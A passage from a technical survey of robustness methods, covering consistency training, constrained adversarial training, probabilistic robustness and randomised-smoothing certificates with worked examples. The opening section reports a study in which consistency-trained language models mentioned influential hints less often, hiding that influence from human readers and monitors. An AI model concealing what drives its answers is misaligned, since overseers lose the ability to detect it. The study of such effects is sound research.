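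Another problem is that BCT constrains the entire response, including parts that developers may want to change. If a prompt contains a hint at a wrong answer, the response to the plain prompt can't mention that hint, so BCT penalises the model for mentioning it even when it has influenced the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two open-weight models. When a hint still changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned the hint much less often, which would make its influence harder for a human reader or a monitoring system to detect.

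Their alternative matches only the rate of one chosen behaviour. If a model picks the hinted answer in 40% of its responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of those to the plain prompt, the method uses reinforcement learning to pull the 40% towards the 5%. Each response to the wrapped prompt receives the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where p is 0.40, p_ref is 0.05, and T is 1 if the response picks the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. Picking the hinted answer earns −0.21 and any other answer earns 0.14. As p approaches p_ref, both rewards shrink to zero. In effect, the method reduces the output distribution to two outcomes and makes only that smaller distribution stable.

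On types of hint not seen in training, rate matching reduced hint-following as much as BCT did in Llama 3.1 8B and more than BCT did in GPT OSS 20B. The models mentioned these hints about as often as before or more often. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but sampled 128 responses to each version of every question. It did not fully protect against concealment, because GPT OSS 20B mentioned the type of hint used in training less often. This may happen when mentioning a hint and following it are so closely linked that rewarding one also affects the other.

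## Training under an explicit limit, for the worst perturbation or for most

With a robustness penalty, the developer has to choose the penalty's weight before training, without knowing how robust the network will be. With constrained training, the developer sets the maximum acceptable loss, and the algorithm adjusts the weight until the network meets that limit. In both cases, the output distribution comes from one network with fixed parameters.

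### A limit and its multiplier

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, look for the network with the lowest clean loss among those with an acceptable loss under attack:

minimise E[L(x, y)] subject to E[max L(x+δ, y)] ≤ c.

E is the average over inputs, and the maximum is over the perturbation set. If L is the usual −log p(y|x), a limit of c = 0.1 means the probabilities of the true labels under attack have a geometric mean of at least e^−0.1, or about 0.90. Replacing the loss under attack with the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs would instead limit the average change in the output distribution.

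Like the average penalty, a limit on the average divergence allows a few inputs to exceed the limit by a lot. The network that did better under the KL penalty despite five large violations has an average divergence of 0.0075, so it would meet a limit of 0.008.

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, a number μ ≥ 0 that sets the price of exceeding the limit. It combines the two losses into one:

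clean loss + μ · (loss under attack − c).

The primal-dual algorithm starts with μ = 0 and alternates between two steps. It trains the network to reduce the combined loss for the current μ, then measures the loss under attack and updates the multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (loss under attack − c)),

where η is a step size. The weight on robustness therefore rises while the network violates the limit and falls when the network has room to spare.

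For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, a clean loss of (1 − w)² and a loss under attack of w², with a limit c = 0.25 and a step size η = 2. For a given multiplier μ, the best w is 1/(1 + μ). At μ = 0, the best w and the loss under attack are both 1, so μ rises to 1.5. The best w is then 0.4 and the loss under attack is 0.16, which is below the limit, so μ falls to 1.32, then to 1.19, and eventually settles at 1, where w is 0.5 and the loss under attack is exactly 0.25. The final μ is also the rate at which the clean loss falls as c rises, so raising c by 0.01 would lower the clean loss by about 0.01.

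Chamon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Ordinary training reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images but less than 15% under a projected gradient descent attack with ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale). Constrained training produced much more robust networks. Compared with adversarial training, it gave higher accuracy on clean images but took up to five times as many passes through the data.

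With c = 0.1, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty weight would have stayed the same throughout. Chamon and colleagues suggest that the large early multiplier moves the network to a region where a small one is enough to keep it robust. To check this, they continued training a constrained network on the clean loss alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on the clean loss from scratch. The method still requires tuning, since they chose c by trial and error to reach particular levels of accuracy under attack.

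### From searching to sampling

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, swap the roles of the two losses. They minimise the loss under attack subject to a limit on the clean loss, so their multiplier weights the clean loss. Robey (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that the same theory and algorithms apply when the objective and constraint are exchanged.

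Their method, DALE, also replaces the search for the worst perturbation. Saying that the maximum loss around an image is at most t amounts to infinitely many constraints, L(x+δ, y) ≤ t, one for each δ. A problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is "semi-infinite". Giving each constraint its own multiplier λ(δ) yields

t + ∫ λ(δ) · (L(x+δ, y) − t) dδ.

The multipliers must add up to exactly one, because otherwise we could lower this expression without bound, by raising t if their sum were more than one or lowering t if it were less. This makes λ a probability distribution over perturbations. The terms in t then cancel, leaving the average loss under λ, so the search for the worst perturbation becomes a search for the distribution with the highest average loss.

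Robey and colleagues consider only distributions that spread over a region, which an algorithm can sample without finding the worst point. The average loss under such a distribution equals the maximum only if a whole region of perturbations shares that maximum, and otherwise can only come close. In their formula for the best distribution, perturbations with a loss below some threshold have probability zero, and the rest have probabilities proportional to how far their loss exceeds it. The right threshold is unknown in practice, so DALE uses zero, which makes each perturbation's probability proportional to its loss.

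Suppose the perturbation set has four equally large regions with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 3. Uniform sampling gives an average loss of 1. Sampling in proportion to the loss puts 75% of the draws in the worst region and gives an average of about 2.4, much closer to the maximum of 3.

DALE draws its samples with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each gradient step:

δ ← Π(δ + η · ∇ log L(x+δ, y) + √(2ηT) · ξ),

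where Π again moves the result back into the perturbation set, ξ is random noise and T controls its strength. Without the noise, this is close to projected gradient descent. Since the sampler also follows gradients, a network that masks its gradients could probably mislead it as well.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 8 per pixel on the 0–255 scale:

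| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, clean loss at most 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, clean loss at most 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, clean loss at most 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, multiplier fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, multiplier fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

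A looser limit on clean loss allowed more robustness, as intended. With a limit of 1.0, DALE beat TRADES on both measures. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 the margin was smaller, 94.5% against 94.0% under a ten-step attack. Both attacks rely on gradients, so a stronger suite of attacks might lower all of these figures.

They conclude from the runs with a fixed multiplier that DALE's strong results depend on adjusting it. The figures only partly support this. None of the ten fixed values they tried reached 50% accuracy under attack, but a fixed value of 0.1 beat DALE with a limit of 0.5 on both measures. An explicit limit may help mainly by letting the developer set the clean loss in advance, rather than by producing better networks. The thesis claims less than the original paper, saying that DALE performs similarly to the best existing methods and sometimes outperforms them.

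### What carries over to new inputs

During training, the algorithm can check the limit only on the training images. Chamon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one of the networks that minimise the combined loss at the best multiplier has a constrained loss of at most c + ζ on new data. One of their formulas for the excess is

ζ = B · √([1 + ln(4(2N)^d / p)] / N),

where B is the largest possible loss, N the number of training examples, p a permitted probability of failure and d the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a type of network can fit arbitrary labels. With N = 50,000 and d = 1,000,000, ζ is about 15B. A bound of 15 times the largest possible loss rules nothing out. The theorem shows that the limit carries over given enough data, but by this formula 50,000 images are far too few for a large network.

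The theorem also requires networks rich enough that one network can closely imitate the average of several others. Suppose there are only three networks to choose from:

| Network | Clean loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 |

B is the best network that meets the limit of 0.5, but no multiplier μ gives it the lowest combined loss. A has the lowest when μ is below 0.5, and C does when μ is above 0.5. The algorithm therefore keeps switching between A, which violates the limit, and C, which is more robust than necessary. For a convex loss such as −log p, averaging the outputs of A and C would give losses of at most 0.3 and 0.5, so a fourth network that reproduced this average would solve the problem.

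Chamon and colleagues prove only that the last network training produces has a combined loss close to the best achievable value, so that network could be A. Their guarantee about the limit applies on average to a network drawn at random from all those the algorithm passed through, and half of those could be A. To save time, they update the multiplier without fully training the network at each step, and they acknowledge that the theorems don't cover this.

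The theorem is also hard to apply to adversarial attacks, because it assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, while an attack changes with the network. Robey and colleagues work with the true worst case, but they must assume that the worst-case loss on the training images is close to the worst-case loss on new ones. They cite growing evidence for this in deep networks but don't prove it. Their limit is on the clean loss, so the guarantee of nearly meeting it applies to clean performance. Neither theorem proves that the label of any particular image is safe from attack.

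Chamon and colleagues argue that penalties lack even this guarantee, because standard theory covers only the sum of the losses. But they assume in their proof that, for every network, each loss on the training data is close to its average on new data. Under that assumption, a network trained with a penalty would also generalise on each loss and would lack only a stated target.

In *Semi-infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for a different primal-dual algorithm, which handles infinitely many nonconvex constraints. Adversarial robustness is one of their motivations, but their experiments are on learning several tasks in order of priority.

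### Requiring robustness to most perturbations

A developer could also require robustness to most perturbations instead of the worst one. The probabilistic robustness of an image is the probability that the classifier still labels it correctly after a perturbation drawn at random from a given distribution over the perturbation set, such as uniform noise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require this probability to be at least 1 − ρ for a small tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier may mislabel up to 1% of the random perturbations of a single image. The robustness event in the Omega program also has a 99% threshold, but its remaining 1% consists of people whose label changes under a deliberate attack.

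Robustness to the worst perturbation requires a much larger margin than robustness to most perturbations, because a random perturbation shifts a linear score far less than an attack does. For example, an image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. If its score is w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, and perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of ε = 0.5, an attacker can shift the score by 0.5, while the shift from a random perturbation has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. If the score is 0.1 above the decision boundary, an attacker can change the label with a fifth of the allowed distance. A random perturbation would have to shift the score by 11 standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10²⁶ draws.

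In this example, a margin of 0.021 is enough to keep the label unchanged under 99% of random perturbations, but keeping it unchanged under all of them requires a margin of more than 0.5. Robey and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and two classes of normally distributed inputs, the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness at any fixed ρ above zero shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. The extra error from requiring robustness to every perturbation doesn't shrink.

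For instance, suppose the class centres are each two standard deviations from the boundary, and the perturbations are half a standard deviation long. In 3,072 dimensions, the best classifier has an error of 2.3% without any robustness requirement, 2.4% if 99% of perturbations must be harmless, and 6.7% if all of them must be. Robey and colleagues present the weaker requirement as a way around the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In high dimensions, it is also only slightly stricter than requiring ordinary accuracy, at least for a linear classifier.

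### Training on the worst few per cent

The natural quantity to minimise is the loss that all but a share ρ of perturbations stay below. It is hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. Suppose that 95 of 100 random perturbations have a loss of 0.2, four have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 6. With ρ = 0.05, the conditional value at risk is the average of the last five, which is 2. The average over all 100 is only 0.29. The algorithm computes the conditional value at risk by minimising

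α + E[max(L − α, 0)] / ρ

over a single number α. This is a convex problem whatever the network, and it needs only random perturbations, which makes training much cheaper than with a multi-step attack. But even the worst of many random perturbations is far weaker than an attack. In the linear example, the largest shift among 1,000 draws is typically about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the attacker.

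The CIFAR-10 experiments used uniform noise of up to 8 per pixel. The last two columns show the share of test images that met the requirement:

| Training | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial training | 84.4% | 47.1% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 88.6% |

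Probabilistically robust learning was almost six points ahead of the best alternative at ρ = 0.01 and lost almost no clean accuracy, but it gave no protection against a deliberate attack. That lead was smaller on other data, at 1.8 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 0.2 points on MNIST. Lowering ρ increased accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

### When the noise is unknown

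Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of perturbations, which developers rarely know. Real noise is often neither uniform nor independent of the image. For example, camera noise can be stronger in dark areas, and motion blur depends on an object's speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, 2025) therefore define robustness by the worst distribution in a family. They search for it by training a flexible mixture of normal distributions to cause as many errors as possible.

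For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 per pixel, robustness was 99.6% under uniform noise, 88.3% under the learned distribution and 9.3% under projected gradient descent. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the figures were 99.2%, 60.2% and 2.8%. Some of these figures exceed the networks' clean accuracy (86.4% on CIFAR-10), so they can't be percentages of all test images classified correctly, and they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

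Measured robustness also depends on whether the noise distribution can adapt to each image. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, robustness was 95.2% when the same distribution had to be used for every image and 90.3% when it could vary by image. Wang and colleagues prove that if the distribution can also concentrate on a single point, this measure equals ordinary adversarial robustness. Their search may miss worse distributions, so its figures are upper estimates of robustness within the family of allowed distributions.

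In *PRASS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues adapt the noise distribution during training and use a risk measure that counts every sampled loss but gives the largest the most weight. On CIFAR-10, 87.0% of test images met the requirement at a tolerance of 1%, compared with 78.7% after ordinary training. Accuracy under a deliberate attack was only 5.1%.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train on attacks but aim for probabilistic robustness. They use Langevin dynamics to sample points that are close to the image and high in loss. They weight each point in proportion to exp(−β · loss), so the points with the highest loss count slightly less than the others.

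They justify this with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, written in terms of a KL divergence between two distributions over images. When their definitions are substituted in, the bound simplifies to

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under the noise) / (lowest loss at any misclassified point).

The true label has a probability of at most one half at a misclassified point, so the loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least about 90%. Improving the bound requires lowering the average loss on noisy images, which ordinary training with added noise also does. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that, with enough samples per image, their theoretical gradient converges to the gradient of this average.

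The practical algorithm is different, since it uses one sampled attack per image and a very small β, such as 0.001. In the tests below, the noise scale of 0.2 was the largest they tried. The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and AT-PR is a 2025 method that changes the attack in adversarial training to target probabilistic robustness:

| Training | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | Probabilistic robustness, noise 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, noise 0.2 |
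|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 40.6% | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

Compared with adversarial training, the new method gained 3.6 points at the larger noise level and lost 13.3 points under attack. Ordinary training did badly at that noise level, so random noise can be a hard test. Training against attacks helps a great deal if the noise is strong enough.

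The benefit of the weighting is less clear. With β = 0.001, the weights of two examples with losses of 0 and 5 differ by only 0.5%. Removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-100 from 67.1% to 64.0% for one type of network but left it at 59.8% for another. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to cause a three-point drop, which could instead come from variation between training runs.

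### Where nobody is attacking

The weaker demand is easiest to justify for systems that face noise but no attacker, such as the autonomous systems described in *PRASS*, whose sensors and GPS suffer from bad weather and electromagnetic interference. Nobody selects this noise to cause an error, so a perturbation that arises once in 10²⁶ draws has no practical importance. Protecting against it anyway would mean more errors in everyday use. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, DALE misclassified 15% of clean images, while probabilistically robust learning misclassified only 6%. *PRASS* also quotes an international safety standard, according to which some residual risk always remains, and argues that designers should aim for acceptable risk instead of complete immunity.

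The acceptable error rate may be much lower than the tolerances in these experiments. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the noise in each frame is independent, a tolerance of 1% allows a wrong label about every three seconds. A tolerance of one in a million allows one about every nine hours. Confirming that rate for a single image with 95% confidence requires testing about three million random perturbations without an error.

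## Adding noise so that the limit holds by construction

A network that performs well under random noise can still fail under a deliberate attack, as the results for probabilistically robust learning show. But if the classifier itself adds noise to every input, its performance under noise does yield a guarantee against attacks. Repeated draws of the noise for the same input produce a distribution of outputs, and the noise limits how far that distribution can move, whatever the network's weights are. Training therefore doesn't have to enforce the limit.

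### Similar inputs, similar distributions

The stability constraint has a close relative in work on fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wanted people who are similar for the purposes of a decision, such as a credit card offer, to have similar chances of each outcome. Their classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes and must satisfy

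D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where d measures how different the two people are and D how different their distributions are. If d is the distance between two images multiplied by τ/ε, this condition implies the stability constraint. It is also stricter, since a change a tenth as large may move the output only a tenth as far.

When the inputs are people, the hard part is choosing the distance metric d, and Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. For images, a norm is used to measure distance instead.

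Their condition also holds after any further processing of the output. For example, if an advertising network assigns people to categories in this way, any rule that picks an advert using only the category satisfies the same limit.

The condition generalises differential privacy, which protects individual records in a database by adding randomness to the answers computed from it. A random algorithm A is differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

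P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

Small values of β and γ mean that one record has little effect on the distribution of outputs. (The usual letters are ε and δ, which already have other meanings here.)

### From privacy to a robustness certificate

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, runs the network many times with fresh noise, and picks the label with the highest average softmax probability. Further processing doesn't weaken differential privacy, so the layers after the noise can be arbitrarily complex.

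The privacy inequality also applies to averages of scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the two highest average probabilities are p₁ and p₂, and the noise is large enough for the inequality to cover every perturbation of norm L. The top label's average is then at least (p₁ − γ)/e^β after an attack, and any other label's average is at most e^β·p₂ + γ. The label cannot change if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which means

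p₁ > e^(2β)·p₂ + (1 + e^β)·γ.

With Gaussian noise on the pixels, the required standard deviation is σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β, which holds for β up to 1. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the best choice of β and γ certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.195.

PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on a network as large as Inception, which classifies images from ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Lecuyer and colleagues avoided retraining Inception from scratch by putting the noise into a small separate network in front of it. Certified accuracy was 60% at a radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the noise lowered ordinary accuracy by about nine percentage points.

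### Deriving a radius in two steps

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) named this family of methods randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The methods usually count votes instead of averaging probabilities. An ordinary network, called the base network, labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. From here on, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of votes for the top two labels.

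Li and colleagues certify this classifier by comparing the noise before and after an attack. An attack moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. At any noisy image z, the logarithm of the new density divided by the old one is

(‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²) / (2σ²) = (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²).

KL(new‖old) is the average of this quantity when the noise is centred on x + δ. In that case z − x equals δ on average, so

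KL(new‖old) = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²).

The base network then turns each noisy image into a label. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between them. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of votes is therefore also at most ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

This is the stability constraint with τ = ε²/(2σ²). It holds at every input and for every base network, even an untrained one. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of norm 0.25 can shift the distribution of votes by at most 0.125 in KL divergence.

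The second step uses the threshold for a label change. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the top label cannot change while KL(new‖old) is below 0.511. With σ = 0.5, the label is therefore safe if

‖δ‖² / 0.5 < 0.511, or ‖δ‖ < 0.505.

That is more than two and a half times the radius from PixelDP. Li and colleagues' full method searches over all Rényi divergences, which raises the radius slightly, to 0.516.

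### The tight bound

Cohen and colleagues proved that the label is safe for every ‖δ‖ below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius in the example is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.641.

Their proof asks which base network, among all those with the observed vote shares at x, would lose the most votes when the noise moves by δ. With two labels, it is a network whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. After the attack, its top label still has a vote share of

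Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which falls to one half exactly when ‖δ‖ reaches R.

The KL argument gives a smaller radius because it describes the shift in the noise only by its KL divergence. It therefore allows for every distribution of votes within that divergence, including many that no network could produce from Gaussian noise. At a distance of 0.505, where the KL guarantee ends, even the worst-case network gives the top label 61% of the votes. The KL divergence between the original and shifted noise is 0.511 at that distance, but it falls to at most about 0.30 after the network assigns each noisy image one of two labels.

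No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, but a particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base network answers "dog" on a short interval around 0 and "cat" everywhere else. If 40% of the noisy copies of 0 fall in the interval, "cat" wins at 0 with 60% of the votes and wins by more at every other input. The smoothed classifier's label never changes, yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.25. For a linear classifier with two labels, the certificate equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

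Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, extend the approach to arbitrary noise distributions. An f-divergence has the form

Σ pᵢ · f(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL(Q‖P), and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Their method bounds the divergence between the original and shifted noise, then uses convex optimisation to find the worst result for the label among all distributions within that bound. The noise need not be on the input. *CRFL* (2021) applies the same framework to noise on a model's weights, to certify jointly trained models against hidden backdoors.

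### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so the certificate uses estimates from samples. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first labels 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then labels 100,000 fresh copies and computes a lower confidence bound on that label's share, which it uses as p₁. All the other votes might go to one other label, so it sets p₂ to 1 − p₁, and the radius becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

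They set the probability of a false certificate to at most 0.1% per image. This probability comes from the random noise, so an attacker can't raise it by choosing a particular image. Over 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

More samples give a larger radius. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 900 of 1,000 votes has a certified radius of about 0.56, while one that wins 90,000 of 100,000 has a radius of about 0.63. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because a small share of dissenting votes might have escaped the sample:

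| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours.

Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. The classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Most of the images it abstained on with 100 copies were ones it would have misclassified anyway.

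The certificate rules out attacks that replace the certified label with a wrong one, but not attacks that make the classifier abstain. A perturbation slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier will then often abstain.

### Why the certificate does not cover the base network

The certificate applies to the majority vote, so it does not cover the deployed model if a developer certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the base network without noise.

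The base network and the smoothed classifier can differ completely near an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28. Practically none of the noisy copies land within a distance of 1 from the original. The base network could mislabel the clean image and everything within that distance, and the vote would hardly change. For the same reason, an adversarial example for the base network is usually weak evidence about how the smoothed classifier behaves.

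The base network needs to recognise noisy images. Ordinary training doesn't prepare it for them, so developers usually add noise of the same strength during training. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was close to zero.

### How much noise to add

For fixed vote shares, the radius is proportional to σ. But more noise also hides more of the image, so the base network makes more mistakes and the winning label's share falls. Cohen and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10. The figures are the percentages of test images with a correct label certified at each ℓ2 radius, and a radius of 0 gives ordinary accuracy:

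| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, for example, 100,000 votes can't certify a radius above 0.95 for any image.

On ImageNet, 49% of images had a certified correct label at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, with σ chosen separately for each radius. Ordinary accuracy at those two settings was 67% and 44%. A perturbation of norm 1 could change a single value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 on the 0–255 scale.

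Later work has improved on these 2019 figures, partly by removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, cleans each noisy copy, and an off-the-shelf classifier then labels it. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as the base network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this method with a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Training a network specifically for smoothing can still work better on easy data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares the two approaches on MNIST. At a radius of 0.75, a diffusion model followed by a pretrained classifier had a certified accuracy of 90.2%, while a network trained with SmoothMix had 96.9%.

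Another improvement is to choose σ separately for each image. But the proof assumes that an attack only moves the centre of the noise. If the attack could also change σ, the vote might shift by more than the theorem allows. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

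Their method needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, it improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

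### The ℓ∞ norm in high dimensions

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much less useful when an attacker may change every pixel slightly. Changing each of d values by c produces a perturbation of ℓ2 norm c√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers a change of only R/√d per value. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.641 covers a change of about 3 per value on the 0–255 scale. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a radius of 1 covers a change of less than one step per value. Robustness tests often allow changes of up to 8 per value, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

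Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice as much noise, since averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified ℓ2 radius doubles, but √d does too, so the guaranteed change per value stays the same.

For Gaussian noise, no better conversion is possible from the vote shares alone. A worst-case network exists for every direction of attack, including the one that changes every value by c.

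Other noise distributions have a similar limit. Suppose the noise is independent for each value, with standard deviation s. The sum of all the values then has standard deviation s√d, and the attack shifts this sum by cd. If s is much smaller than c√d, a base network that depends only on the sum could give one label almost every vote before the attack and almost none after it. No certificate based on vote shares can rule this out, so s has to be roughly as large as c√d. For a change of 8 on an ImageNet photograph, that is about 12 times the full range from black to white, which would make the photograph unrecognisable.

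Lecuyer and colleagues concluded from their ℓ∞ experiments that a practical defence would need tighter bounds. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes converting Gaussian ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ ones as the state of the art for ℓ∞ smoothing.

### Cutting the cost of certification

Two methods from 2026 replace most of the noisy passes with a prediction of the vote shares. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image in a single pass. The surrogate's predictions may be too high, so the method measures their errors on a separate set of images by comparing each prediction with a lower bound computed from real noisy copies. It then chooses an offset at least as large as nearly all of these errors and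 subtracts it from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.93 and the offset is 0.03, the certificate uses 0.90.

RRISE replaces up to 10,000 noisy passes per image, and its certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary sampling. Preparing the training data takes a lot of computation, so the method yields a net saving only after about 100,000 images.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one from ordinary sampling, where the confidence level holds for every image, including one chosen by an attacker. Here the guarantee holds with high probability only for an image drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an attacker's image is not drawn that way. The surrogate is an ordinary network without noise, so a perturbation might make it overestimate the vote share or return the wrong label, even where the smoothed classifier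 would be safe.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a surrogate network nor training with noise. The method treats the network's internal features as a linear function of the pixels for inputs close to the image, which makes the effect of Gaussian noise on the label scores easy to calculate. It then approximates the resulting label probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Sampling from this distribution takes far less computation than running the network again.

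This cut the computation per image nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than with ordinary smoothing and justify their certificates theoretically.

However, their confidence interval measures only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. If that distribution gives the top label too large a share, drawing more samples will only make the wrong figure more precise. The linear approximation is less accurate at the large noise levels needed for useful radii. A direct check would be to classify 100,000 real noisy copies of each of some certified images and compare the vote shares with those from the Dirichlet distribution.

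## Verifying the output distribution of a finished probabilistic model

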